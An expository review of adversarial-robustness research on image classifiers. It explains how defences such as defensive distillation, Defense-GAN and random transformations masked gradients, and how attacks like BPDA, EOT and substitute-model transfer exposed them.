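| l0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| l2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| l∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

### What changed with the temperature

Carlini and Wagner tested whether a higher temperature makes networks more robust by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older pixel attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as the defence's designers had reported. But the mean distance to the adversarial examples found by the new l2 attack, which should grow if networks become more robust, had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

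The CIFAR-10 results are less clear. Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation had added "almost no value", but the l2 distortion their attack needed rose by about 80%, and the l∞ distortion by nearly as much. They reported the temperature experiment only for MNIST, so it doesn't explain this rise. Either the decision boundary had moved or the attack was a little worse at finding small distortions.

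The gain is small in absolute terms either way. An l2 distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by fewer than 3 of the 256 brightness levels, compared with about 1.5 for the ordinary network. The l∞ average of 0.023 is also within the common limit of 0.031. Roughly doubling a very small distance is some improvement, but much less than the fall in attack success from 87.89% to 5.11% had suggested.

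FGSM also receives zero gradients from a distilled network, so dividing the logits by T should have fixed the attack. It didn't, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they were "unable to explain this phenomenon".

The distances in the table show at least that FGSM missed adversarial examples that existed. In Papernot and McDaniel's July test, FGSM almost always failed at T = 100, although it could change each pixel by 0.3. On distilled MNIST networks of the same kind, the l∞ attack needed only 0.18 on average for a random target and 0.25 for the hardest of the nine targets. FGSM is also weak when it has to reach a particular class. On an ordinary MNIST network, it reached 42% of random targets, even when Carlini and Wagner allowed any step size.

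### Saturated networks

The same mistake soon occurred in a defence inspired by biology. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) observed that the branches of a biological neuron often behave like switches, fully on or fully off. A weak disturbance rarely flips a switch, so they trained artificial networks to work in the same way.

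Each unit of a neural network passes its input h through a fixed function. The sigmoid, for instance, is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σ φ(h), summed over all the units in all the layers

Here φ is small when the unit sits on a flat part of its curve. For the sigmoid, φ is the slope of the curve. For the ReLU, which outputs zero for every negative input, it is max(0, h). They raised λ gradually during training, and the units moved onto the flat parts, a condition called saturation.

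On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a saturated convolutional network classified 98.45% of FGSM images correctly, compared with 5.62% for an ordinary network and 83.83% for one trained on adversarial examples. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried attacks with many steps. In one, they gave up on turning a 3 into a 7 after 30 million steps, although the image had kept moving away from the original.

They also traced how the output changed along a straight line from an image of one class to an image of another. In the saturated networks, the output stayed almost constant over long distances and then changed abruptly where the class changed. They expected this flatness to protect the network because a gradient-based attacker would have trouble crossing the flat region. But the abrupt change may also lie close to the original image.

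In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's components were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every component was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged and the network classified it correctly. On the remaining images, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

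Their remedy resembles division by T. They made a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, used its gradient to compute adversarial images, and tested those images on the original saturated network. Accuracy under FGSM fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. For a ReLU network, where the saturation was in the softmax, they scaled down the last layer, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. The images stayed within the same limit as before, so the saturated networks had already been vulnerable when the earlier attacks failed.

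Brendel and Bethge didn't have the original code and could not rule out that their networks differed from the ones Nayebi and Ganguli had trained. They also repaired only FGSM, not the multi-step attacks. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the reported robustness to be more than a numerical effect.

### Substitute models and the name "gradient masking"

The attacks described so far repaired the defended network's gradients, which requires access to its weights. A transfer attack does not use those gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which four of the five designers of defensive distillation co-wrote, showed that this kind of attack works against the defence.

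The difficulty for Papernot and colleagues was to train a good substitute on the target's labels without sending too many queries. Random noise made poor queries, and substitutes trained on it learned nothing useful. The method that worked goes as follows:

1. Collect a small set of realistic images, for instance ten of each digit.
2. Ask the target for their labels and train the substitute on them.
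3. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel a fixed step, such as 0.1, in the direction of the sign of the substitute's derivative for the label that the target gave.
4. Ask the target to label the new images, retrain the substitute on the enlarged set and repeat.

Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images lead to 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because the target's labels there are the most useful for learning the boundary. After 800 queries, FGSM images built on simple substitutes with ε = 0.3 fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94%.

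To test defensive distillation, Papernot and colleagues trained distilled MNIST networks at temperatures T = 5, 10 and 100. FGSM worked poorly when applied directly to these networks, but images made by applying it to an undistilled substitute fooled them at all three temperatures. The researchers suggested that distillation reduces the gradients only near the training points. The substitute still has the gradients that the distilled network lacks, and adversarial examples made with them fool both networks.

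"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that build "a model that does not have useful gradients". Its example was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. The classifier's output jumps from one label to another and is constant in between, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Earlier work had nevertheless fooled such classifiers with adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of them. Hiding the directions in which a model is sensitive does not remove the sensitivity, and an attacker can learn those directions from another model.

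The same paper includes a comparison with adversarial training. The rates below are the shares of images on which an FGSM attack with ε = 0.3 succeeded.

| Size of the changes used in training | Attack computed on the defended model | Attack computed on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |

An attacker who has the defended model's own gradients knows more than one who works from a copy, and should do better. In the first row, the attack from the copy succeeded almost four times as often, so the model's gradients must have been misleading. In the second row, both attacks nearly always failed. Papernot and colleagues inferred that training a model to resist only very small input changes masks its gradients, while training against larger changes also protects it from transferred examples. They tested only FGSM, so the second row is weaker evidence of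 robustness than the first is of masking.

### High-confidence examples

A transferred adversarial example can fail because it only just crosses the first model's boundary, while the second model's boundary lies slightly further on. Carlini and Wagner addressed this with a constant, κ, in their attack. With κ = 20, the search continues until the target's logit on the first model exceeds all the others by 20. This changes the image more but places the example well inside the wrong class.

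They first trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily between κ = 0 and κ = 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was distilled, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40, so its boundary was harder for transferred examples to cross. The higher κ may reflect a slightly larger input margin, or just a boundary whose shape differs more from the first network's.

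Carlini and Wagner proposed that the designers of any defence test the defended model directly with a strong attack, and also show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended model do not transfer to it. A defence can block the flow of gradients completely and still fail the transfer test.

Examples also transfer between temperatures. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, studied an attacker who sees the probabilities of all the classes but not the logits. In principle this attacker loses nothing, because the softmax formula gives

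log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

and the attack by Carlini and Wagner uses only differences between logits. In practice the distilled network returns probabilities that the computer has rounded to 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Liu and colleagues added a tiny constant to each probability to keep the logarithm finite, and random noise to the image at every step to move the search out of flat regions. At T = 5, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time without the noise and more than 85% of the time with it. At T = 100, it succeeded only about 35% of the time even with the noise.

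Liu and colleagues next built adversarial examples on the network distilled at T = 5 and tried them on networks distilled at higher temperatures. The success rate stayed close to its level at T = 5. This suggests that adversarial examples existed for the high-temperature networks and the direct attack had failed to find them, although Liu and colleagues described those networks as too robust for the attack.

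### The Boundary Attack

Transfer attacks need a second model that resembles the first. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced an attack that needs only the label that the model assigns to each image it receives. Most attacks start from the original image and look for a way out of its class. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that is already in the wrong class and moves towards the original:

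1. Start from any image that the model places in another class, such as random noise. For a targeted attack, start from a picture of the target class.
2. Take a random step that keeps the distance to the original image the same.
3. If the model still gives a wrong label, take a small step towards the original, and keep the new image if its label is still wrong.
4. Repeat until even very small steps towards the original restore the correct label.

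The attack first moves the image toward the boundary, then along it in random steps that bring it closer to the original. It adjusts the length of the random steps so that about half of them leave the image in the wrong class. On a small enough scale the boundary is nearly flat, so a random step along it has an even chance of ending on either side. If far fewer than half succeed, the steps are too long.

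The Boundary Attack's drawback is the number of queries it needs. To attack a large ImageNet network, it used about 1.2 million predictions per image, averaged over 20 images. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and as many gradient computations, and DeepFool used fewer than 50 predictions and gradient computations combined. On undefended networks, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were close in size to those of the best gradient-based attacks. Like those attacks, it can get stuck in a local minimum, and repeated runs on one image ended at two different perturbations of similar size.

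Brendel and colleagues then attacked networks distilled with Carlini and Wagner's code. With distillation, the median squared distance per pixel rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on MNIST and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. After taking square roots, the distance increased by about 8% on MNIST and about 50% on CIFAR-10. FGSM found no adversarial examples on either distilled network.

The Boundary Attack also had to make larger changes to fool the distilled CIFAR-10 network, and saturated probabilities can't explain this because the attack uses neither gradients nor scores. In white-box tests by Liu and colleagues, an attack reached all its targets on an undistilled CIFAR-10 network when it could change each value by up to 7 brightness levels, but it needed about 10 on distilled networks. Three different attacks gave similar results, so distillation probably did move the boundary a little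 on CIFAR-10, although almost all of the apparent protection came from masking.

### Extended defensive distillation

In 2017, Papernot and McDaniel responded with *Extending Defensive Distillation*, which proposed a version meant to stop both transfer attacks and optimisation attacks. The new version still trains a second network on labels made with the help of a first, but it keeps the temperature, which had caused the earlier problem, at 1 throughout.

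The new labels carry a measure of the first network's uncertainty. Dropout is a technique that switches off randomly chosen units, normally only during training. Papernot and McDaniel left it on and ran each training image through the first network N = 20 times. Where the network is unsure, the logits z vary more from run to run, and their spread around the mean z̄ is

σ(x) = (1/N) · Σₘ Σⱼ (zⱼᵐ(x) − z̄ⱼ(x))²

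where m counts the runs and j the classes. The second network has one extra class for outliers, an idea taken from *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017). Each training image gets a label of

α · σ(x)/σₘₐₓ for the outlier class, and the remainder for the correct class

where σₘₐₓ is the largest spread in the training set and α is 0.9. An image with half the maximum spread thus gets 0.45 for "outlier" and 0.55 for its own digit. The second network should learn to call an input an outlier when it lies far from the familiar data, which is where the designers expected adversarial examples to be. A further term in the training loss, based on the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, was meant to deal with very small changes.

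The defender now succeeds if the network gives an altered image its correct label or rejects it as an outlier, and the attacker succeeds only if the network assigns another digit. On MNIST, the extended method classified 97.28% of unaltered images correctly, about one percentage point less than an undefended network, and rejected fewer than 1% of them. It correctly classified or rejected a large share of the examples from FGSM-style and pixel attacks as long as the l2 distance stayed below 4. At distances above 5, the changes began to alter the digit visibly.

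Papernot and McDaniel found that Carlini and Wagner's attack still evaded the extended defence when its confidence setting, κ, was between 2 and 2.5. They also built adversarial examples on separate models, both defended and undefended, and these fooled the extended network about as often as direct attacks did. If the network's gradients had been masked, the transferred examples should have fooled it clearly more often than direct attacks, so this is reasonable evidence that the extended defence masked gradients less than the original.

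*Extending Defensive Distillation* fixed the numerical fault in the original defence but did not show that an adaptive attacker would fail. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. They tested the defence on a single data set of digits and applied existing attacks directly, without designing one around the outlier class or the uncertainty labels.

Some later tests of defensive distillation repeated the original mistake. *TEAM* (2020) reported that distillation was very effective against most existing attacks, including FGSM and DeepFool, but only marginally effective against the paper's own new attack. It explained that FGSM and DeepFool failed at a temperature of 100 because every component of the gradient they followed was zero.

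As late as 2024, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* presented distillation as a successful defence based on its results against FGSM. An undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 79% of images correctly before the attack and 55% after it. A network distilled at a temperature of 100 classified 87% correctly under attack, more than the undefended network did on clean images. Zero gradients would produce this result if the distilled network was also more accurate on clean images, because FGSM would leave the test images unchanged.

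## Obfuscated gradients and the nine defences re-tested in 2018

Defensive distillation masked its gradients as a side effect of training. Many later defences include a step that damages the gradient, such as rounding every pixel or resizing the image at random before the network classifies it. Athalye and colleagues named this kind of gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. They found it in seven of the nine new defences they re-tested, and broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

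All nine defences came from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. From the 13 defence papers it had accepted, Athalye and colleagues picked those that claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but offered no mathematical proof. They kept to the limits each defence's designers had set and confirmed that they could reproduce the original figures with the original, weaker attacks. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked the whole test set and counted any wrong label as a success. ImageNet has many similar classes, such as dog breeds, so confusing two of them would prove little. They therefore took 1,000 random ImageNet images and tried to make the classifier assign each one a randomly chosen wrong label.

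### Shattered gradients

A gradient is shattered when it doesn't exist or is wrong, often because some step of the defence has no useful derivative. Rounding is a simple case. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel x to the nearest tenth, u, and the classifier then computes the output margin

s(u) = 2.8 − 5u

A pixel of 0.52 becomes 0.5, which gives a margin of 0.3 and a correct prediction. By the chain rule, the derivative of the margin with respect to x is −5 times the derivative of u with respect to x. The derivative of u is zero here because a tiny change to x leaves u at 0.5. It is also zero everywhere else except at the jumps, such as 0.55, where no derivative exists. FGSM and PGD therefore leave the pixel unchanged.

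Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, gets round this. A computer finds a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the model from input to output, and the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the steps from the output back to the input. BPDA keeps the true forward pass, but on the backward pass it uses the derivative of a smooth function that resembles the troublesome step. Rounding returns almost the same number it receives, so the function u = x, with a slope of 1, will do. The gradient becomes −5 · 1 = −5, which tells the attacker to brighten the pixel. With a limit of 0.05 and steps of 0.02, the attack goes like this:

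| Step | Pixel x | Rounded value u | Output margin | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0 | −5 |

The first step leaves the rounded input unchanged, but the second crosses a jump and flips the prediction. Without rounding, the margin reaches zero at x = 0.56, so the input margin is 0.04. Rounding removes the gradient, but it also moves the label change to 0.55, which reduces the input margin to 0.03 and makes this pixel slightly easier to attack.

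The same reasoning covers any defence that cleans an image with a function g before passing it to a classifier f, as long as g(x) stays close to x. The attacker uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), computed at u = g(x)

and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the defended model, including g, on the current image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the cleaned image g(x).
3. Apply that gradient to the uncleaned image x, take a step, and bring the result back within the limit.
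4. Repeat until the real defended model misclassifies the image.

If the troublesome step does not resemble the identity function, the attacker needs another differentiable function that approximates it. This approximation should replace the step only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used one on both passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations than usual.

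BPDA generalises the straight-through estimator, a trick for training networks that contain discrete steps. Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate BPDA with JPEG compression, which returns nearly the same picture but loses gradients because it rounds values. JPEG compression was one of five input transformations in an ICLR defence that kept more than 60% accuracy on ImageNet in its designers' tests. The others included reducing the number of colours and rebuilding the image from patches of clean ones. Athalye and colleagues attacked each transformation separately and reduced accuracy with the strongest one to 0%.

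*Thermometer encoding* is a less obvious case. The defence, which *Thermometer Encoding* (2018) introduced, replaces each pixel value x with a row of l digits:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Since no gradient passes through the encoding, they wrote their own attack on the discrete codes, which they also used for adversarial training. Under this attack, with an l∞ limit of 0.031, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 50% with the encoding alone and 80% when adversarial training was added.

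For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max(x − k/l, 0), 1 )

which is zero below each level and rises with a slope of 1 above it. For x = 0.66, the first six entries are 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, and the rest are 0. The attack now knows which entries will respond if the pixel changes. It cut the accuracy of the encoding alone to 1% with a limit of 0.015 and to 0% with 0.031. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained against the designers' weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

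An attacker doesn't need to know that the encoding is there. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, fooled networks that use it by training a substitute on their logits for noisy copies of the test images. BPDA also worked on defences outside the original nine. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) reports that it reduced the accuracy of Pixel Deflection, a defence that replaces some of the image's pixels, to 0%.

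### Stochastic gradients

Some defences draw random numbers for every prediction, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. An attacker who computes the gradient once gets it for a single draw, but the model will use a different draw when it classifies the finished image.

One ICLR defence enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331. *NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, gives the number of possible positions for an image of side r as (331 − r + 1)². Adding these up over all the sizes gives about 12,500 versions of each image. The defence needs no training, and an entry that combined it with adversarial training came second in a 2017 competition for defences.

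The strongest attack its designers tried optimised an image against a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They ruled out optimising against a larger set as "computationally impossible" and thought it might not converge. Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted, producing images that worked for the chosen sizes and positions but not for new ones.

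The remedy, Expectation over Transformation or EOT, aims at the average over all the random transformations t instead of at any particular one. The attacker looks for an allowed image x′ that maximises

E[ L(f(t(x′)), y) ]

where E stands for the average over the defence's random choices. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

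∇ E[ L(f(t(x′)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σᵢ ∇ L(f(tᵢ(x′)), y)

Each step of the attack draws a new sample of the 12,500 versions, so the attacker never has to list them all.

Averaging gradients over several draws helps an attack that follows signs, because the average is more likely than a single draw to have the right sign. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is 0.2 and each draw adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single draw then has the right sign 58% of the time, the average of 10 draws 74% of the time, and the average of 100 draws 98% of the time.

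Using EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a network defended by random resizing and padding to 0% with an l∞ limit of 0.031. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes using similar random transformations in an attack, which made the attack's images more likely to fool other models.

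### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defence made entirely of differentiable steps can also have useless gradients if it has too many steps. The gradient through a chain of steps is the product of their derivatives. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks the gradient to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 makes it about 190 million times larger.

Defense-GAN contains such a chain. It uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic picture of a digit. Given an image x, the defence uses gradient descent to search for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. The designers expected this to remove adversarial changes, because the generator had learned to produce only ordinary digits.

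They tested it by computing gradients through the whole search. Even with no limit on the size of the change, this attack fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time. The low success rate pointed to a fault in the attack, because an attacker with no limit can replace the image with a picture of another digit.

Reparameterization avoids the long chain by changing what the attacker searches over. Suppose the defence first applies a cleaning function g and then a classifier f. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that g leaves unchanged:

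g(h(z)) = h(z), and therefore f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))

The gradient with respect to z now passes through f and h once each, and the search inside g drops out. For Defense-GAN, the generator can serve as h, because an ideal search would return any picture that the generator can draw exactly as it is. The attack minimises

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

which has the same form as Carlini and Wagner's attack. Here ℓ is a loss that falls as the picture moves towards a wrong class. After 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, the attack succeeded every time. The images needed changes about 1.46 times as large as those that fooled the unprotected classifier, so restricting the attacker to the generator's pictures gave a little real protection.

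That result, however, assumes that Defense-GAN's search is perfect. The real search stops before finding the closest picture, so it changed the adversarial examples slightly, and they often no longer fooled the classifier. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, treating the search as the identity function on the backward pass, but this lowered accuracy only to 55%.

At the ICML conference that summer, they presented the rest as a challenge to other researchers. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, met it in a 2019 revision of their paper. They also searched over z, but combined this with EOT by maximising

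E[ L( C(G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖), y ) ]

where C is the classifier, L a loss based on its logits, and τ random noise that the formula scales to length σ. An image that maximises this average has to keep fooling the classifier when something shifts it a little in any direction, which is roughly what the imprecise search does. Accuracy fell to 3% with the same settings and limit on the change, and to 5% with the settings that the designers of Defense-GAN had recommended.

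### The accuracy left

These are the results that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018. The l2 limits are averages per pixel.

| Defence | Data | Limit | Gradient problem | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l∞) | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (l2) | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l∞) | Shattered | 5% |
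| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (l∞) | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l∞) | Vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (l2) | Vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (l∞) | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (l∞) | None found | 15% |

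PixelDefend, which is similar to Defense-GAN, uses a model of ordinary images to nudge each input towards a more probable picture. Song et al. (2018), in *PixelDefend*, reported that it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest attack from 32% to 70%. They considered attacking the whole system but thought that vanishing gradients and the amount of computation ruled it out. BPDA avoids both problems because it skips the cleaning step in the backward pass. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no more protection than adversarial training alone.

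Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an input's distances to its nearest neighbours are spread. It tends to be higher for adversarial examples, so a detector can use it to flag them. Athalye and colleagues built high-confidence adversarial examples against the plain classifier, without needing a gradient through the detector. The detector accepted 97% of them as ordinary images, compared with 98% of the unaltered test images.

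The two defences without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The PGD version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy. RobustML, a website that tracks such claims, lists 46% for it at almost the same limit, so the re-test had not pushed accuracy below the original evaluation's result. This defence changes the network's weights so that the loss stays low across the allowed region, and leaves the attacker a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues warned that it was hard to apply to ImageNet and that training against l∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

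A defence can have useful gradients and still be weak. Cascade adversarial training, which also trains on adversarial examples made for an earlier model, kept only 15% accuracy at half the perturbation limit, where PGD training kept more than 70%. But its designers had run a strong attack and claimed only 16%, so their claim stood.

An attacker needs only one working method to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack within the limit can succeed. Athalye and colleagues called this an asymmetry, and the re-tests illustrate it. Most of the ICLR papers had spent about half their length on evaluation, which Athalye and colleagues described as a serious effort. They still urged designers to try as hard as they could to prove their own defence wrong, and to assume that the attacker has read the paper. Limits on the attacker's computing time don't help the defender much. A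 model that takes ten times as long to attack as another is no more robust if both have the same adversarial examples.

### Replies and a correction

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the defences' designers, and some of the replies narrow what the re-tests refuted. One group said it had never meant local intrinsic dimensionality as a defence, only as a way to study adversarial examples. Another said its input transformations might hold up better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the system rebuilds an image from patches. That is a weaker claim than white-box security, and the re-test didn't cover it.

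Another objection was that some defences had several parts and the attacks had broken each part separately. Athalye and colleagues conceded this, but replied that several weak defences together don't usually make a strong one. They also acknowledged that they had mostly not tested the defences combined with adversarial training.

The most serious correction concerned stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. Their defence switches off random units in every layer of a finished network. It makes r draws per layer, with replacement, and the chance of drawing unit j is proportional to the size of its output hⱼ:

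pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|

The network keeps a unit if at least one draw selects it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. It divides the unit's output by this probability to keep the average unchanged, and sets the other units to zero. The designers based this on game theory, in which the best strategy is often random when one side's gain is the other's loss, because an opponent can prepare for a fixed strategy.

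Athalye and colleagues criticised Dhillon and colleagues' original evaluation for relying on a single gradient step and a single random draw. That was not quite fair, at least to the March 2018 version of the paper, in which Dhillon and colleagues averaged gradients over many draws and included an attack with many steps. In the re-test, Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten draws per step and reported 0% accuracy.

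Two years later, Guneet Dhillon and Nicholas Carlini, one from each side of the dispute, found that the re-test had attacked the wrong model. They explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) that the original defence averages its outputs over many runs of the network, a step Carlini's copy had left out. This made each prediction noisier, and the copy needed twice the prescribed number of draws to stay accurate on ordinary images. Once the mistake was corrected, the 2018 attack no longer worked, reaching its target class less than half the time even after 10,000 steps.

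A different attack still broke the defence. Adversarial examples built on the plain network, without any pruning, reached their targets 70% of the time, which strongly suggested masking. Dhillon and Carlini therefore ran the forward pass with pruning and the backward pass without it. This attack, which is BPDA with the original network as the stand-in, reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The 2018 conclusion about this defence was correct, but the experiment behind it was invalid. One successful attack is enough to refute a defence, provided it works on the defence as its designers specified it. Dhillon and Carlini noticed the error because both teams had published their code, and they thought the need for a different number of draws should have revealed it earlier.

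### Where BPDA and EOT fall short

Both techniques can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Dhillon and Carlini cautioned that BPDA gives the attack an incorrect gradient and often weakens the attack unless applied carefully. The effect can be large, as with Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence that applies a random selection of image transformations in random order. Its designers reported that it withstood attacks using both BPDA and EOT, and in 2023 Mucsányi and colleagues still ranked it among the best defences available.

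A year earlier, in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT and compared ways of computing the gradient. BaRT's designers had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used these imitations on the backward pass. The table gives the accuracy that remained after the attack on ten ImageNet classes, with an l∞ limit of 16/255 and 40 attack steps.

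| Gradient on the backward pass | All transformations | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients, with imitations only where none exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

In the last column, every transformation has an exact gradient, so the attack needed no imitations. The trained imitations did worse than the identity function, which ignores the transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues suggested several reasons. One was that each output pixel of an imitation network could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network couldn't imitate a crop that moves parts of a 224-by-224 image much further. Another was that the gradient passes through several imitations in a row, and one bad imitation can spoil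 it.

They then built a defence from differentiable transformations alone, so that attacking it would not require BPDA, and tuned it to be as robust as possible. A standard EOT attack left accuracy at 70.8% on the same ten classes. The gradients were exact but varied greatly between random draws. An attack with a different loss and a better way of handling noisy gradients reduced accuracy to 6.3%.

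## Label smoothing, logit pairing and wider class spacing, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed several defences that changed only the loss a network minimises during training. The result was an ordinary network whose gradients anyone with the weights could compute, with no pixel rounding or random resizing for an attacker to work around. Most of these losses keep the logits small or close together, while one pushes the network's internal representations of the classes far apart. Without adversarial examples in training, most of these defences lost nearly all their reported robustness once someone ran the attacks with better settings. Some gave small gains when combined with adversarial training.

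### Label smoothing and the ideal logit gap

Label smoothing mixes the ordinary training label, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, with a uniform one. With K classes and a smoothing strength of α, the targets are

1 − α + α/K for the correct class, and α/K for each of the others

With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each wrong class. Some papers share α among the wrong classes only, which gives 0.9 and about 0.011. All images of a class get the same targets, whereas in defensive distillation a teacher network computes soft labels for each image.

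The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets. The ratio of two softmax probabilities is the exponential of the gap between their logits, so the ideal gap is

ln(0.91 / 0.01) = ln 91 ≈ 4.5

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, rewrote the loss in terms of the gaps Mᵢ between the correct logit and each of the others:

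L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−Mᵢ)) + (α/K) · Σ Mᵢ

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the gaps grow. With ten classes and nine equal gaps, it falls from 0.094 to 0.0004 as each gap grows from 4.5 to 10. The second term grows with the gaps, so for α = 0.1 the total loss rises from 0.50 to 0.90 over the same range. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, the logits ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, from −0.55 to 4.5 at α = 0.1, and from −0.08 to 0.7 at α = 0.9.

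Unlike label smoothing, defensive distillation inflated the logits until the softmax gradients rounded to zero. At a logit gap of 4.5, the softmax is far from saturated, so if label smoothing masks gradients, it must do so in some other way.

### Squeezing and pairing the logits

Label smoothing limits only the differences between logits. Logits of 1,004.5 and 1,000 suit it as well as 4.5 and 0. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three penalties that act on the logits directly. Each adds one term to the training loss, where z(x) is the list of logits for image x and λ sets the strength:

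- Adversarial logit pairing adds λ · ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖², where x′ is an adversarial example made from x.
- Clean logit pairing adds λ · ‖z(x₁) − z(x₂)‖² for two training images picked at random.
- Logit squeezing adds λ · ‖z(x)‖.

Adversarial logit pairing extends adversarial training, which teaches a network to label an altered picture of a cat as a cat, but not that the altered picture is more like the original than like pictures of other cats. Kannan and colleagues hoped that pairing would teach the network this similarity and lead it to rely on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears.

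The researchers tried clean pairing only as a control, to see how much the pairing term contributed by itself. Two random images usually belong to different classes, so there is no obvious reason to want their logits to match. To their surprise, clean pairing worked well on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They guessed that it worked by making the logits smaller, and tested squeezing to check. Squeezing required almost no extra computation and left 86.4% accuracy under PGD on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Clean pairing and squeezing both depended on adding random noise to the training images.

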